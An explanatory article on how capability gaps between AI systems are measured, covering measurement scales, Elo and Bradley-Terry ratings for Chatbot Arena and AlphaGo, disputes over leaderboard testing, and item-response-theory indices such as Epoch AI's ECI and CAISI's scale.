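# Capability gaps between AI systems: how they are measured and how large they can become

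## What does it mean to say that one AI system is a thousand times more capable than another?

A capability gap between two AI systems is a difference in what they can do, or in how reliably, quickly or cheaply they do it. Developers publish figures for such gaps when they release a product, and many forecasts about the industry depend on whether the gaps could become a few per cent, a factor of ten or a factor of a thousand. Whether the larger figures mean anything definite depends on what was measured and on what kind of scale, even though they sound as exact as the smaller ones.

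Most of these systems are built on a *model*, a network of numerical parameters that a developer adjusts by training it on text, images and other data. A *system* is the model together with its tools, its instructions and the computing power its operator lets it use on a task. The same model can do badly in one system and well in another. For example, a model that can run the code it writes may correct mistakes it would otherwise miss. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and many published comparisons come from benchmarks. The *frontier* is the set of most capable models at a given date. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand.

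### Rankings, intervals and ratios

The usual vocabulary for measurement scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) responded to a British scientific committee that had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens argued that measurement takes several forms, which differ in what changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry.

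An *ordinal scale* shows only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but a mineral at 8 is not twice as hard as one at 4, and the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. On an *interval scale*, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is set by convention. A *ratio scale* also has a true zero, and "twice as much" is meaningful only on this kind of scale.

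Temperature shows the difference. Going from 1°C to 2°C doubles the number. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 33.8 and 35.6 degrees, a rise of about 5%. In kelvins, which count from absolute zero, they are 274.15 and 275.15, a rise of less than 0.5%. The number doubles in Celsius only because that scale puts zero at the freezing point of water. Calendar dates also form an interval scale, so it is meaningless to call one release date twice another. Durations form a ratio scale, so one developer can be twice as many months behind the leader as another.

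According to Stevens, a scale is not a ratio scale if one can add a constant to every value and it still serves its purpose, and it is not even an interval scale if one can square every value and it still does. He also held that only ratio scales properly allow logarithms, and counting orders of magnitude means taking a logarithm. Calling a system "three orders of magnitude more capable" therefore presupposes a zero of capability and some way of establishing that one capability is double another. Stevens thought psychologists could leave zero intelligence undefined because the human attributes they measure usually vary little compared with their total amount.

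Not all statisticians accept his scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who apply it to the design of statistical software ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. But the argument about AI depends only on the arithmetical fact that moving an arbitrary zero changes every ratio.

Exam scores have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Suppose one student answers six questions out of ten correctly and another answers four. The number of correct answers has a true zero, and six is 50% more than four, but we would not conclude that the first student is 50% better at mathematics. If the teacher adds ten easy questions that both students get right, the scores become 16 and 14 out of 20. The first student's advantage shrinks from 50% to 14%, though neither student has become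 better or worse at mathematics. The teacher has in effect added a constant to both scores, which changes their ratio but not the order of the students.

The ratio also depends on what we count. Suppose one AI system solves 99.9% of the tasks in a benchmark and another solves 50%. The first solves about twice as many tasks, but the second fails 500 times as often. The first system's *odds* of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are about a thousand times as high, at 999 to 1 compared with 1 to 1.

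Differences between scores are hardly safer to interpret than ratios. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) uses the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark whose three original tiers contain 300 very hard mathematical problems. A 20-point rise there means that the new model solved 60 more problems. It may be much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one skill that happens to solve 60 similar problems. Finding out which requires looking at the problems themselves, because the score would be the same in both cases.

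### From a score to what people care about

In *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) describes the difficulty in terms of two inferences that every measurement of ability requires. The first is from the score to the trait the test targets, and the second is from that trait to what people care about. For instance, a score on a benchmark of programming exercises is evidence of skill at such exercises, but an employer wants to know how much useful software the system will produce.

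Sometimes both steps are short. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because a stopwatch time measures almost exactly what we mean by speed. A sprinter twice as good as Usain Bolt would finish in about five seconds. But Lewis points out that it is much less clear what it would mean for a footballer to be twice as good as Zinedine Zidane, the French midfielder of the 1990s and 2000s. Running speed has a ratio scale, and faster players are generally better, but footballing ability does not rise in proportion to speed. Ball control and vision matter more, and even the tests of those skills may not have equal units.

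For AI systems the step from score to trait has difficulties of its own. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark result is an inference about capability which evaluators habitually present as a direct reading. The common practice of averaging correct answers rests on an old model from educational testing, in which

observed score = true score + random error,

and the error averages out to zero. Human slips may behave roughly like that. With AI models, the wording of a question, its formatting, the settings under which the model generates text and the surrounding conversation can all push results systematically in one direction. A more realistic equation would add a separate term for each of these, and a benchmark that presents every question in a single wording cannot separate them from the ability it is supposed to reveal. There is also the matter of which ability that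 is. One question may call on factual recall, command of language and several forms of reasoning at once. The *ADELE technical blog* describes one attempt to sort this out, by annotating each question along 18 dimensions of what it demands and then checking whether a benchmark tests what its designers intended.

As a trait improves, most of the gain in value can come either early or late. Lewis contrasts an autopilot with a machine for making scientific breakthroughs. An autopilot that gives the correct control inputs 99% of the time is useless, and nearly all of its value comes from the last fraction of a per cent. A machine that made a breakthrough in 1% of its attempts would already be transformative, and a higher success rate would be a bonus.

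Rankings carry over from one measure to another more easily than ratios do. Let *t* be the trait, *s = f(t)* the score and *v = g(t)* the value of the results. If *f* and *g* both rise with *t*, the system with the higher score also produces the more valuable results. But the ratio of two systems' scores equals the ratio of their values only if both curves are straight lines through zero, or if their bends happen to cancel. A tenfold gap in the trait becomes a thousandfold gap in value if value grows with the cube of the trait, but adds only a fixed amount if value grows with its logarithm.

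Real tests are noisy, so a higher score only makes it more likely that a system is better. Lewis thinks this weaker inference holds as long as score, trait and value correlate positively at each step. But it also requires the errors in the two steps to be unrelated. A developer who trains a model on questions resembling the benchmark may raise its score without making it more useful, or even while making it less useful. Rankings are also less reliable when the trait is really several traits. In December 2025, Lizka noticed that one of two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, had apparently solved about 40% of FrontierMath's easier tiers and 20% of its hardest, while the other had solved about 60% and 5%, so it isn't obvious which was better at mathematics.

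Gaps between AI systems may still be large. The best footballers can be orders of magnitude ahead of the rest in championships and earnings, even though Zidane did not run ten times faster or kick the ball ten times harder than an ordinary professional. Lewis offers several explanations and does not choose between them: tournaments give almost all the rewards to the winners, small advantages compound, or ability comes in steps, with players on each step effectively playing a different game. Any of these could hold for AI. The size of a lead on a benchmark is therefore poor evidence of how large its consequences will be.

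### Quantities that allow a ratio

Some properties of an AI system are measured on a scale with a true zero and equal units, so it is an ordinary factual claim to say that one system has a thousand times as much of such a property as another.

| Quantity | What "a thousand times" means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | On stated tasks, or against a stated opponent, the ratio of successes to failures is a thousand times as high | Whether those tasks resemble the work that matters |
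| Length of task | At the same success rate, the system completes tasks that take skilled people a thousand times as long | Whether a longer task calls for proportionally more ability |
| Computing power | The developer spent a thousand times as many calculations on training or running the system | How much better the results are |
| Number of copies | A thousand instances work at once | Whether many copies can do what one cannot |
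| Speed | The same work takes a thousandth of the time | Whether the work is any better |
| Price | The same work costs a thousandth as much | Whether the system can do anything new |

One of these quantities can grow a thousandfold while another stays the same. If two companies run the same model and one has a thousand times as many chips, that company can run a thousand times as many copies and might complete a thousand times as many routine tasks in a day. But there is no capability gap between the models, and if one copy cannot prove a certain theorem, a thousand copies may not prove it either.

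Speed is similar, in that an operator can roughly halve a model's response time by using more hardware, and few people would say that this made the model cleverer. Extreme differences in speed do count as differences in capability, since an answer from GPT-4 within a second is usually more useful than one from its successor, GPT-5, after a year. If a new model matches an older one with a tenth of the computation, it is ten times as efficient, but, as Lewis notes, it would not necessarily be ten times as capable with equal computation.

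Lizka also trusts studies of how much faster people work with AI, and the profits that AI agents earn. Lewis is least critical of measures based on money. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade measures how much it is worth to them, which is often what people want to know, though it doesn't show how much more capable the upgrade is.

The claim that one system is "a thousand times more capable" than another can be tested against evidence once the speaker names one of these quantities and specifies the tasks and conditions. Without those details, it means only that one system has a large lead of undefined size.

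### The example of the thermometer

Lewis concludes, more bleakly, that there is no good vertical axis for plotting general AI capability, and that the existing numbers are rough indications of it. He includes in this criticism the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, and time horizons, which rate a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. He advises arguing about specifics where possible. Someone worried about AI and cybersecurity, for example, can look at recorded incidents or insurance premiums.

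Psychologists have long disagreed about whether mental attributes are quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports Joel Michell's charge that his colleagues simply assume they are and have never seriously tested the assumption. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh answer that statistical models of test responses indirectly test it, because the assumption can fail to fit the data. Other philosophers think that some concepts, such as poverty, have too many aspects for a single number to capture. General capability seems to be such a concept, and if it is, better benchmarks will not make a single number adequate.

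Still, temperature once seemed hard to quantify too. Early instruments, called thermoscopes, could show only that one thing was hotter than another. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) credits Joseph Black's work, around 1760, with making it possible to distinguish them from true thermometers, which show how large the difference is. Even then, instruments gave different readings, because mercury and alcohol do not expand at matching rates as they warm. The physicist Ernst Mach argued that until people choose a standard fluid, there is no fact about which expands more evenly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a more hopeful account by the philosopher Hasok Chang, in which crude instruments sharpened the concept of temperature, the sharper concept led to better instruments, and after many rounds both became stable.

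Lewis accepts that the study of AI might go the same way, but he does not expect it to soon. It has some advantages over the study of people, since models do not tire and researchers can reset them between tests. However, thermometer fluids all expand in nearly the same pattern as they warm, whereas measures of AI progress follow curves of quite different shapes. AI also has no fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water, and designers keep building new benchmarks around tasks that current models do poorly on.

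He also concedes that people can often rank the sizes of gaps even where they cannot measure them. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and hardly anyone doubts that the second gap is much larger. Similar judgements could support a claim that the leading AI developer is further ahead of the second than the second is of the third. But these judgements fail when the gaps are similar or the systems differ in kind, and they cannot distinguish a gap twice as large from one a thousand times as large.

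## How do wins and losses become a rating gap?

Contests avoid part of the difficulty of measuring capability, because we can count how often one player beats another without having a unit of chess ability. The counts give odds, which have a true zero. Rating systems for chess, Go and chatbots convert these counts into points with much the same formula, so a lead of 100 or 1,200 points has an exact but narrow meaning.

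### From strength to rating

The formula rests on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each competitor has one positive number, its strength. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives the rule in terms of choice: a person facing two options picks each with a probability proportional to its utility. For two players with strengths *a* and *b*, this becomes

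P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

B wins with probability *b* / (*a* + *b*), so the odds of A beating B are *a* / *b*. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. Doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against every opponent, and a player of strength zero would always lose. Strength is therefore measured on a ratio scale. Its unit is arbitrary, because multiplying everyone's strength by the same number leaves all the odds unchanged.

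The model also gives odds for competitors who have never met. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. This assumes that odds multiply, which isn't true in some contests.

Strengths can differ by factors of thousands, so rating systems work with their logarithms. The Elo rating takes its name from Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, and in its usual modern form it is

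rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + a constant.

When we subtract one rating from another the constant disappears, which leaves

rating of A − rating of B = 400 × log₁₀(*a* / *b*).

Every 400 points therefore multiply the odds by ten.

| Gap in points | Odds for the stronger side | Chance of winning | Losses in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% | 360 |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 240 |
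| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 91 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 10 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 1 |

A lead of 1,200 points means the stronger player's odds of winning are 1,000 to 1. But a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400, because the constant added to every rating is a convention.

There are two common ways to turn results into ratings. Chess federations adjust a player's rating as new results arrive, in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results. An analyst can instead use all the games at once to find the ratings that make the observed results most probable. The first method suits people because their skill changes over time, while the second makes better use of the data when the competitors stay fixed, as a released AI model usually does.

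### Rating chatbots by votes

The best-known contest between language models is a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its operators first used Elo scores, then switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model because it gives better statistical estimates.

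*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site counts a tie as one win and one loss, and a clear verdict as two wins for the preferred model. The site then multiplies the fitted scores by 400 and shifts them so that Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, scores 1,114.

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes on text answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, followed by another Google model with 1,520. Meta's best model had 1,512, Anthropic's best had 1,507, and the model in fifteenth place had 1,493. Under the chess convention, the 34-point gap between first and fifteenth means the leader would win about 55% of the votes between the two, with ties split evenly. Against the second-place model, seven points behind, it would win 51%. On software questions,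 the top two models were one point apart.

Models separated by these small gaps may still differ greatly in ability. Suppose the leader won 99% of the votes on a tenth of the questions, and the other nine-tenths were so easy that voters chose at random. The leader would win 54.9% of all votes, a lead of 34 points. On the hard tenth alone, it would be about 800 points ahead. Arena's categories suggest that this matters in practice. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an "Expert" category, containing the hardest 5.5% of questions, that separates models more sharply than a broader "Hard" category containing about a third of all questions.

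The rating is also purely relative, since a model can win by giving the less bad of two bad answers. One advantage is that the rating can stay stable when voters become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher, so new voters cannot explain all of the rise. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

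In the same study, Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from the Arena of August 2024 would score 78% against an average one from May 2023. That is a gap of about 220 points in fifteen months, six times the current gap between first and fifteenth place.

A single score per model also misstates the odds between closely related models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, compared direct results with the results that other matchups imply. Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its clear verdicts against the smaller Llama 3 8B, a gap of 105 points, but their records against shared opponents implied only 60.3%, or 73 points. Across 1.8 million votes, verdicts between versions of the same model were about as lopsided as the formula predicts for a gap 37% larger than their scores show. This is probably because similar answers share most of their quirks, so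 voters judge the few details that differ. The effect hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, but it distorts the comparison between a new version and the one it replaces.

### Style, noise and private testing

Voters may reward the look of an answer as well as its content. To correct for this, Arena uses style control, which adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the fit can attribute some of a model's wins to longer answers or more headings and the rest to the model itself. The correction is hard to get exactly right, because a longer answer sometimes contains more useful content. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard and went back to the plain formula there while it investigated. In May 2026 it corrected two further biases in votes from ordinary chat sessions, one towards the answer on the left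 and the other towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

Close rankings are fragile even without bias. Huang and colleagues searched for the few votes with the most influence on the order, deleted them and refitted the ratings. Deleting 0.003% of the votes changed the top model in the Arena data they examined. Because they chose the votes for their influence, the same number of random errors would have much less effect. Still, the result is a reason not to give much weight to first place when the leaders are only a few points apart.

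The longest dispute concerns developers who test several versions in secret. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 that year. Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of variants they dropped. If ratings contain random error, the highest of many tends to be too high, so a developer who releases that variant starts with an inflated score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

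Estimates of how much this practice raises a rating differ. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another, about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena replied that the researchers had arbitrarily picked the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew scores, and that this width determined the gain. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note making Arena's case, adds that the simulation did not separate variants that score higher by luck, which is a bias, from variants that score higher because they are better, which a leaderboard is meant to find.

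In a small experiment, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, which received 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models in between. Arena pointed out that the margins of error, around 20 points either way, overlap. That fairly answers the charge that the site rates identical models differently, but errors of this size still inflate a score picked as the best of many. If 27 identical copies each had a margin of 20 points, the best would on average score about 20 points too high. In the current table, 20 points separate first place from fifth. Even Arena's figure of 11 points is larger than the gap between first and second, so the dispute is really about how long the distortion lasts.

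The software developer Simon Willison thought Arena's first response missed the point. Arena had said that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, but the developer can still choose that model because of its score. Since September 2025, Arena has dealt with lucky scores by marking the score of a model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release.

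It does not deal with developers who train their models to please Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data. In a training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, which limits what the experiment can show about the leaderboard.

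### Very large gaps in Go and chess

In board games the gaps are far larger. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reported ratings for successive versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. AlphaGo Master then won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself.

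| Version | Rating | Odds for AlphaGo Zero that the gap implies |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | – |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 6.6 to 1 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | about 4,100 to 1 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | about 127,000 to 1 |

AlphaGo Zero won 89 games in a 100-game match against AlphaGo Master, slightly more than the 87 that their ratings predict.

The larger odds are harder to check. An earlier, smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training, beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. At 95% confidence, this shows only that AlphaGo Lee's chance of winning each game was below about 3%, which corresponds to a gap of at least 600 points. Confirming odds of 1,000 to 1 directly would take about 3,000 games without a defeat. Ratings thousands of points apart therefore depend on chains of closer matchups, and on the assumption that odds multiply along the chain.

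DeepMind's researchers included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because AlphaGo's ratings came out unrealistically high without games against humans. Programs trained in the same way can exploit each other's weaknesses, so a small improvement can produce a lopsided score between them. The excess that Bakshi and colleagues found between related chatbots is consistent with this.

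The Go paper also shows how much stronger a system can be than the model it uses. AlphaGo Zero normally used its neural network to search through possible continuations before it moved. When it simply played the network's first choice, its rating was 3,055. Search made the same trained network more than 2,100 points stronger, which corresponds to odds of over 200,000 to 1.

Chess engines are also much stronger than humans, though the size of the gap is less certain. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest official rating of any human player, 2,882, in 2014. In recent years the volunteers who run the Computer Chess Rating Lists have rated the strongest engines at around 3,600. If the two scales are comparable, the gap of roughly 700 points means odds of more than 50 to 1 in the engine's favor. However, engines earn those ratings against other engines, and humans now play hardly any serious games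 against them on equal terms. In one of the last famous matches, in 2006, the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik by 4 points to 2. Engines have improved enormously since then, so the two scales may no longer match, and the true gap could be larger or smaller than the ratings suggest.

### Draws, luck and circular results

Chess ratings count a draw as half a win, which compresses the gaps between very strong players. Suppose one engine wins ten games out of a hundred against another and draws the other ninety. It scores 55%, which puts it only 35 points ahead, although it never lost. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, an opponent good enough to draw every game would stay level with a perfect player. Organisers of engine tournaments reduce the number of draws by starting games from unbalanced positions. This reveals differences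 in skill, but also makes the size of the gap depend on the positions they choose.

Luck has a similar effect, but it matters less in longer contests. If the better player has a 55% chance of winning each round, their rating lead over a single round is 35 points. In matches of 101 rounds, they win about 84% of the time, and the lead is nearly 300 points. With 1,001 rounds, their odds of winning exceed 1,000 to 1 and the lead passes 1,200 points, even though neither player's ability has changed. A slight advantage in each step can therefore produce a thousandfold advantage in winning, provided there are enough steps and the errors are independent.

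Results can also be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, and then no set of strengths can describe them. Something like this happens in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The exploiting programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. Yet they played Go badly, and human amateurs could beat them. A rating would have to place them above KataGo and below the amateurs, which is impossible because KataGo is stronger than the amateurs. Circular results seem to matter less in votes on chatbots. Bakshi and colleagues report that models which allow for them predict Arena votes hardly any better than models which don't.

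Even when none of these problems arises, a win shows who did better but not by how much. Consider two sprinters who run 100 metres in 9.8 and 9.9 seconds on average, with times that typically vary by two hundredths of a second. The faster one will win about 5,000 races for every one she loses, which is a rating lead of nearly 1,500 points, but she is only 1% faster. In a race or a chess tournament the prize goes to the winner, so the odds may be the right thing to measure, but most work has no opponent. If one system writes slightly better code than another on 999 tasks out of 1,000, its odds of winning are 999 to 1, but those odds don't measure how much the improvement is worth to a customer.

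## How are scores from different tests put on one scale?

Most work doesn't involve an opponent, so evaluators usually compare AI systems by counting how many tasks they solve. This works tolerably well for models released a few months apart, but over several years every benchmark proves too hard for the older models or too easy for the newer ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. The far later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A test can distinguish only between models that score somewhere in the middle. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

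Models also rarely take the same tests. Ho and colleagues collected results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, but found only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Developers have little reason to run a new model on a test that its predecessors already solved, and old models would fail most of the new tests. There may be no benchmark on which a model from 2023 and one from 2026 both have informative scores.

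### Linking exams through shared students

Schools have a similar problem when students sit different exams. If Anna scores 80% on an easy exam and Ben scores 50% on a hard one, we can't tell who is the better student. But suppose Carla took both exams and scored 80% on the easy one and 30% on the hard one. Anna did as well as Carla on the easy exam, and Ben did better than Carla on the hard one, so Ben is probably the better student.

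Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method for making such inferences about all the students and all the questions at once. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question on a single scale. In its simplest form the rule is

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))),

where e is about 2.718. A student whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it. The odds of a correct answer are e^(ability − difficulty), so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds by 2.7 on every question. This is the Bradley-Terry rule from chess ratings with questions as the opponents: a correct answer is a win for the student and a wrong one is a win for the question.

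Real questions also differ in how sharply they separate students. If luck or ambiguous wording affects the answers, strong students will do only slightly better than weak ones. Many versions of IRT therefore give each question a second number, its slope, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty.

### What a gap means on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to AI models, with the framework that Ho and colleagues developed at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It treats a whole benchmark as though it were one exam question and uses the model's average score on it. The reason is practical, since many developers publish averages but not their answers to individual questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

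expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles and has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08.

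To find what a gap between two models means, we can treat the expected scores as chances of success and turn them into odds. When we divide one model's odds by the other's, the difficulty cancels out:

ratio of odds = e^(slope × gap in ECI points).

| | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 25% | 39% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 72% | 59% |
| Points needed to rise from 20% to 80% | about 13 | about 35 |
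| Effect of an 8-point gap on the odds | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Gap needed for a thousandfold ratio of odds | about 33 points | about 86 points |

For an 8-point gap, the exponent is 0.21 × 8 = 1.68 on ARC-AGI and 0.08 × 8 = 0.64 on WeirdML. A thousandfold ratio needs an exponent of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, and dividing that by each slope gives the last row. A 33-point gap multiplies the odds by a thousand on ARC-AGI but only by about fourteen on WeirdML, so we can't convert a gap in points to a ratio of odds without naming a benchmark.

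Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since then. At that pace, a gap of 33 points equals a little over two years of progress at the frontier, and a gap of 86 points equals about six years.

### How Epoch AI fits the index

Epoch AI cannot observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so it estimates all three from the scores. It used to search for the one set of values that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. On 4 November 2026 it announced a switch to a Bayesian method, which it says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, the range of values the analyst considers possible beforehand, and then gives more weight to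 the values that explain the data well.

Epoch AI starts with benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1. It includes a model if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, where benchmarks are most informative, and then uses all of that model's scores. It raises scores below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers scores above 0.999 to 0.999. It uses no information about a model's developer, release date or training compute.

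That small adjustment limits how large a gap any one benchmark can show. A model that solves 99.99% of a test looks the same as one that solves 99.9%, so the largest advantage the test can show over a model that scores 50% is a thousandfold. Larger gaps on the index must come from chains of increasingly difficult benchmarks, much as the largest rating gaps in Go come from chains of closer matchups.

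Epoch AI's prior for capabilities and difficulties gives equal probability to every value between −50 and 50 on the raw scale used for the calculation. Epoch AI also estimates from the data how much slopes typically vary between benchmarks, which pulls the slope of a benchmark with few results towards the typical value.

The method also has to allow for noise, since no model scores exactly what the formula predicts. Epoch AI assumes that scores scatter around the expected score with

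standard deviation = 2 × noise × √(expected score × (1 − expected score)),

where each benchmark has its own noise level. If that level is 0.1, a model that should score 50% will typically land within about 10 percentage points of it, and a model that should score 99% within about 2. The scatter follows a beta distribution, a bell-like curve that, unlike the ordinary bell curve, cannot go below 0 or above 1.

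Many different sets of values predict exactly the same scores. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves every predicted score the same, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. So does doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the zero and the unit by convention, requiring the raw difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of one.

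A program then draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, choosing sets more often the better they agree with the scores and the priors. It does this in four independent runs, and Epoch AI accepts the result only if the runs agree. It converts each set to the published scale by stretching and shifting it until Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150:

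ECI = 130 + 20 × (raw capability − Sonnet's) / (GPT-5's − Sonnet's).

Epoch AI publishes a model's ECI as the average of its values across all the draws. The middle 90% of those values form the model's credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the model's capability if the assumptions are right.

The two anchor models have the same value in every draw, so they have no interval. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to the anchors, so it tends to be wider for models farther from them. In a table that Epoch AI published before the switch, GPT-5.1 had 149.6 points (interval 148.6 to 150.8), the original GPT-4 had 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1), and StableLM, a small model from 2023, had 54 (33 to 72).

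Ratios of ECI values are meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius. The Rosetta Stone paper set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, and on its scale GPT-5's capability (2.65) is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (1.81). On the ECI, GPT-5's score (150) is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (130).

Epoch AI accepts this but claims that the intervals are meaningful, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other quantities need not rise linearly with the index. When it launched the ECI, for instance, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete.

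### A scale with one slope

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, has a scale on which a given difference in points corresponds to a fixed ratio of odds. CAISI fits the simplest form of IRT, in which tasks differ in difficulty but share one slope, to results on individual tasks. If two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds of success is e^(difference in capability), whatever the task's difficulty.

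CAISI multiplies the result to get points like those of a chess rating. In its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI says that a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the rule as a factor of ten for every 400 points, which is the same after rounding. A thousandfold difference in odds is therefore 1,200 points on any task, whereas on the ECI it can be 33 or 86 points.

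In May, CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, each plus or minus 28 points. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. The raw scores look much closer. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI, the two models scored 79% and 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds were only 4.4 times DeepSeek's.

Part of the discrepancy is expected when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model's odds of solving each task are 100 to 1 for half the tasks and 1 to 100 for the other half, so it solves 50% overall. A second model with 14 times the odds on every task would solve nearly all the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, or 56% overall. Its odds on the whole benchmark would be only 1.3 times the first model's. The ratio of odds per task can therefore be much larger than the ratio calculated from average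 scores. Since the ECI uses averages, its ratios are not comparable with CAISI's.

The constant ratio holds only if all tasks separate models equally sharply. CAISI says it chose this form because it is simple and predicts results well. Epoch AI lets this sharpness, or slope, vary because benchmarks clearly differ in it, so its scale has no constant ratio. If the tasks in CAISI's tests also differ in slope, its factor of ten per 400 points is a kind of average, too low for some tasks and too high for others.

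CAISI has better control over its data than Epoch AI, which combines its own test results with scores from developers and independent leaderboards. CAISI ran the models with the same agent software and fixed budgets, and it committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results. Its May scale used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It weighted five fields equally (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and gave each benchmark within a field equal weight. In July, CAISI also fitted a scale for cybersecurity alone.

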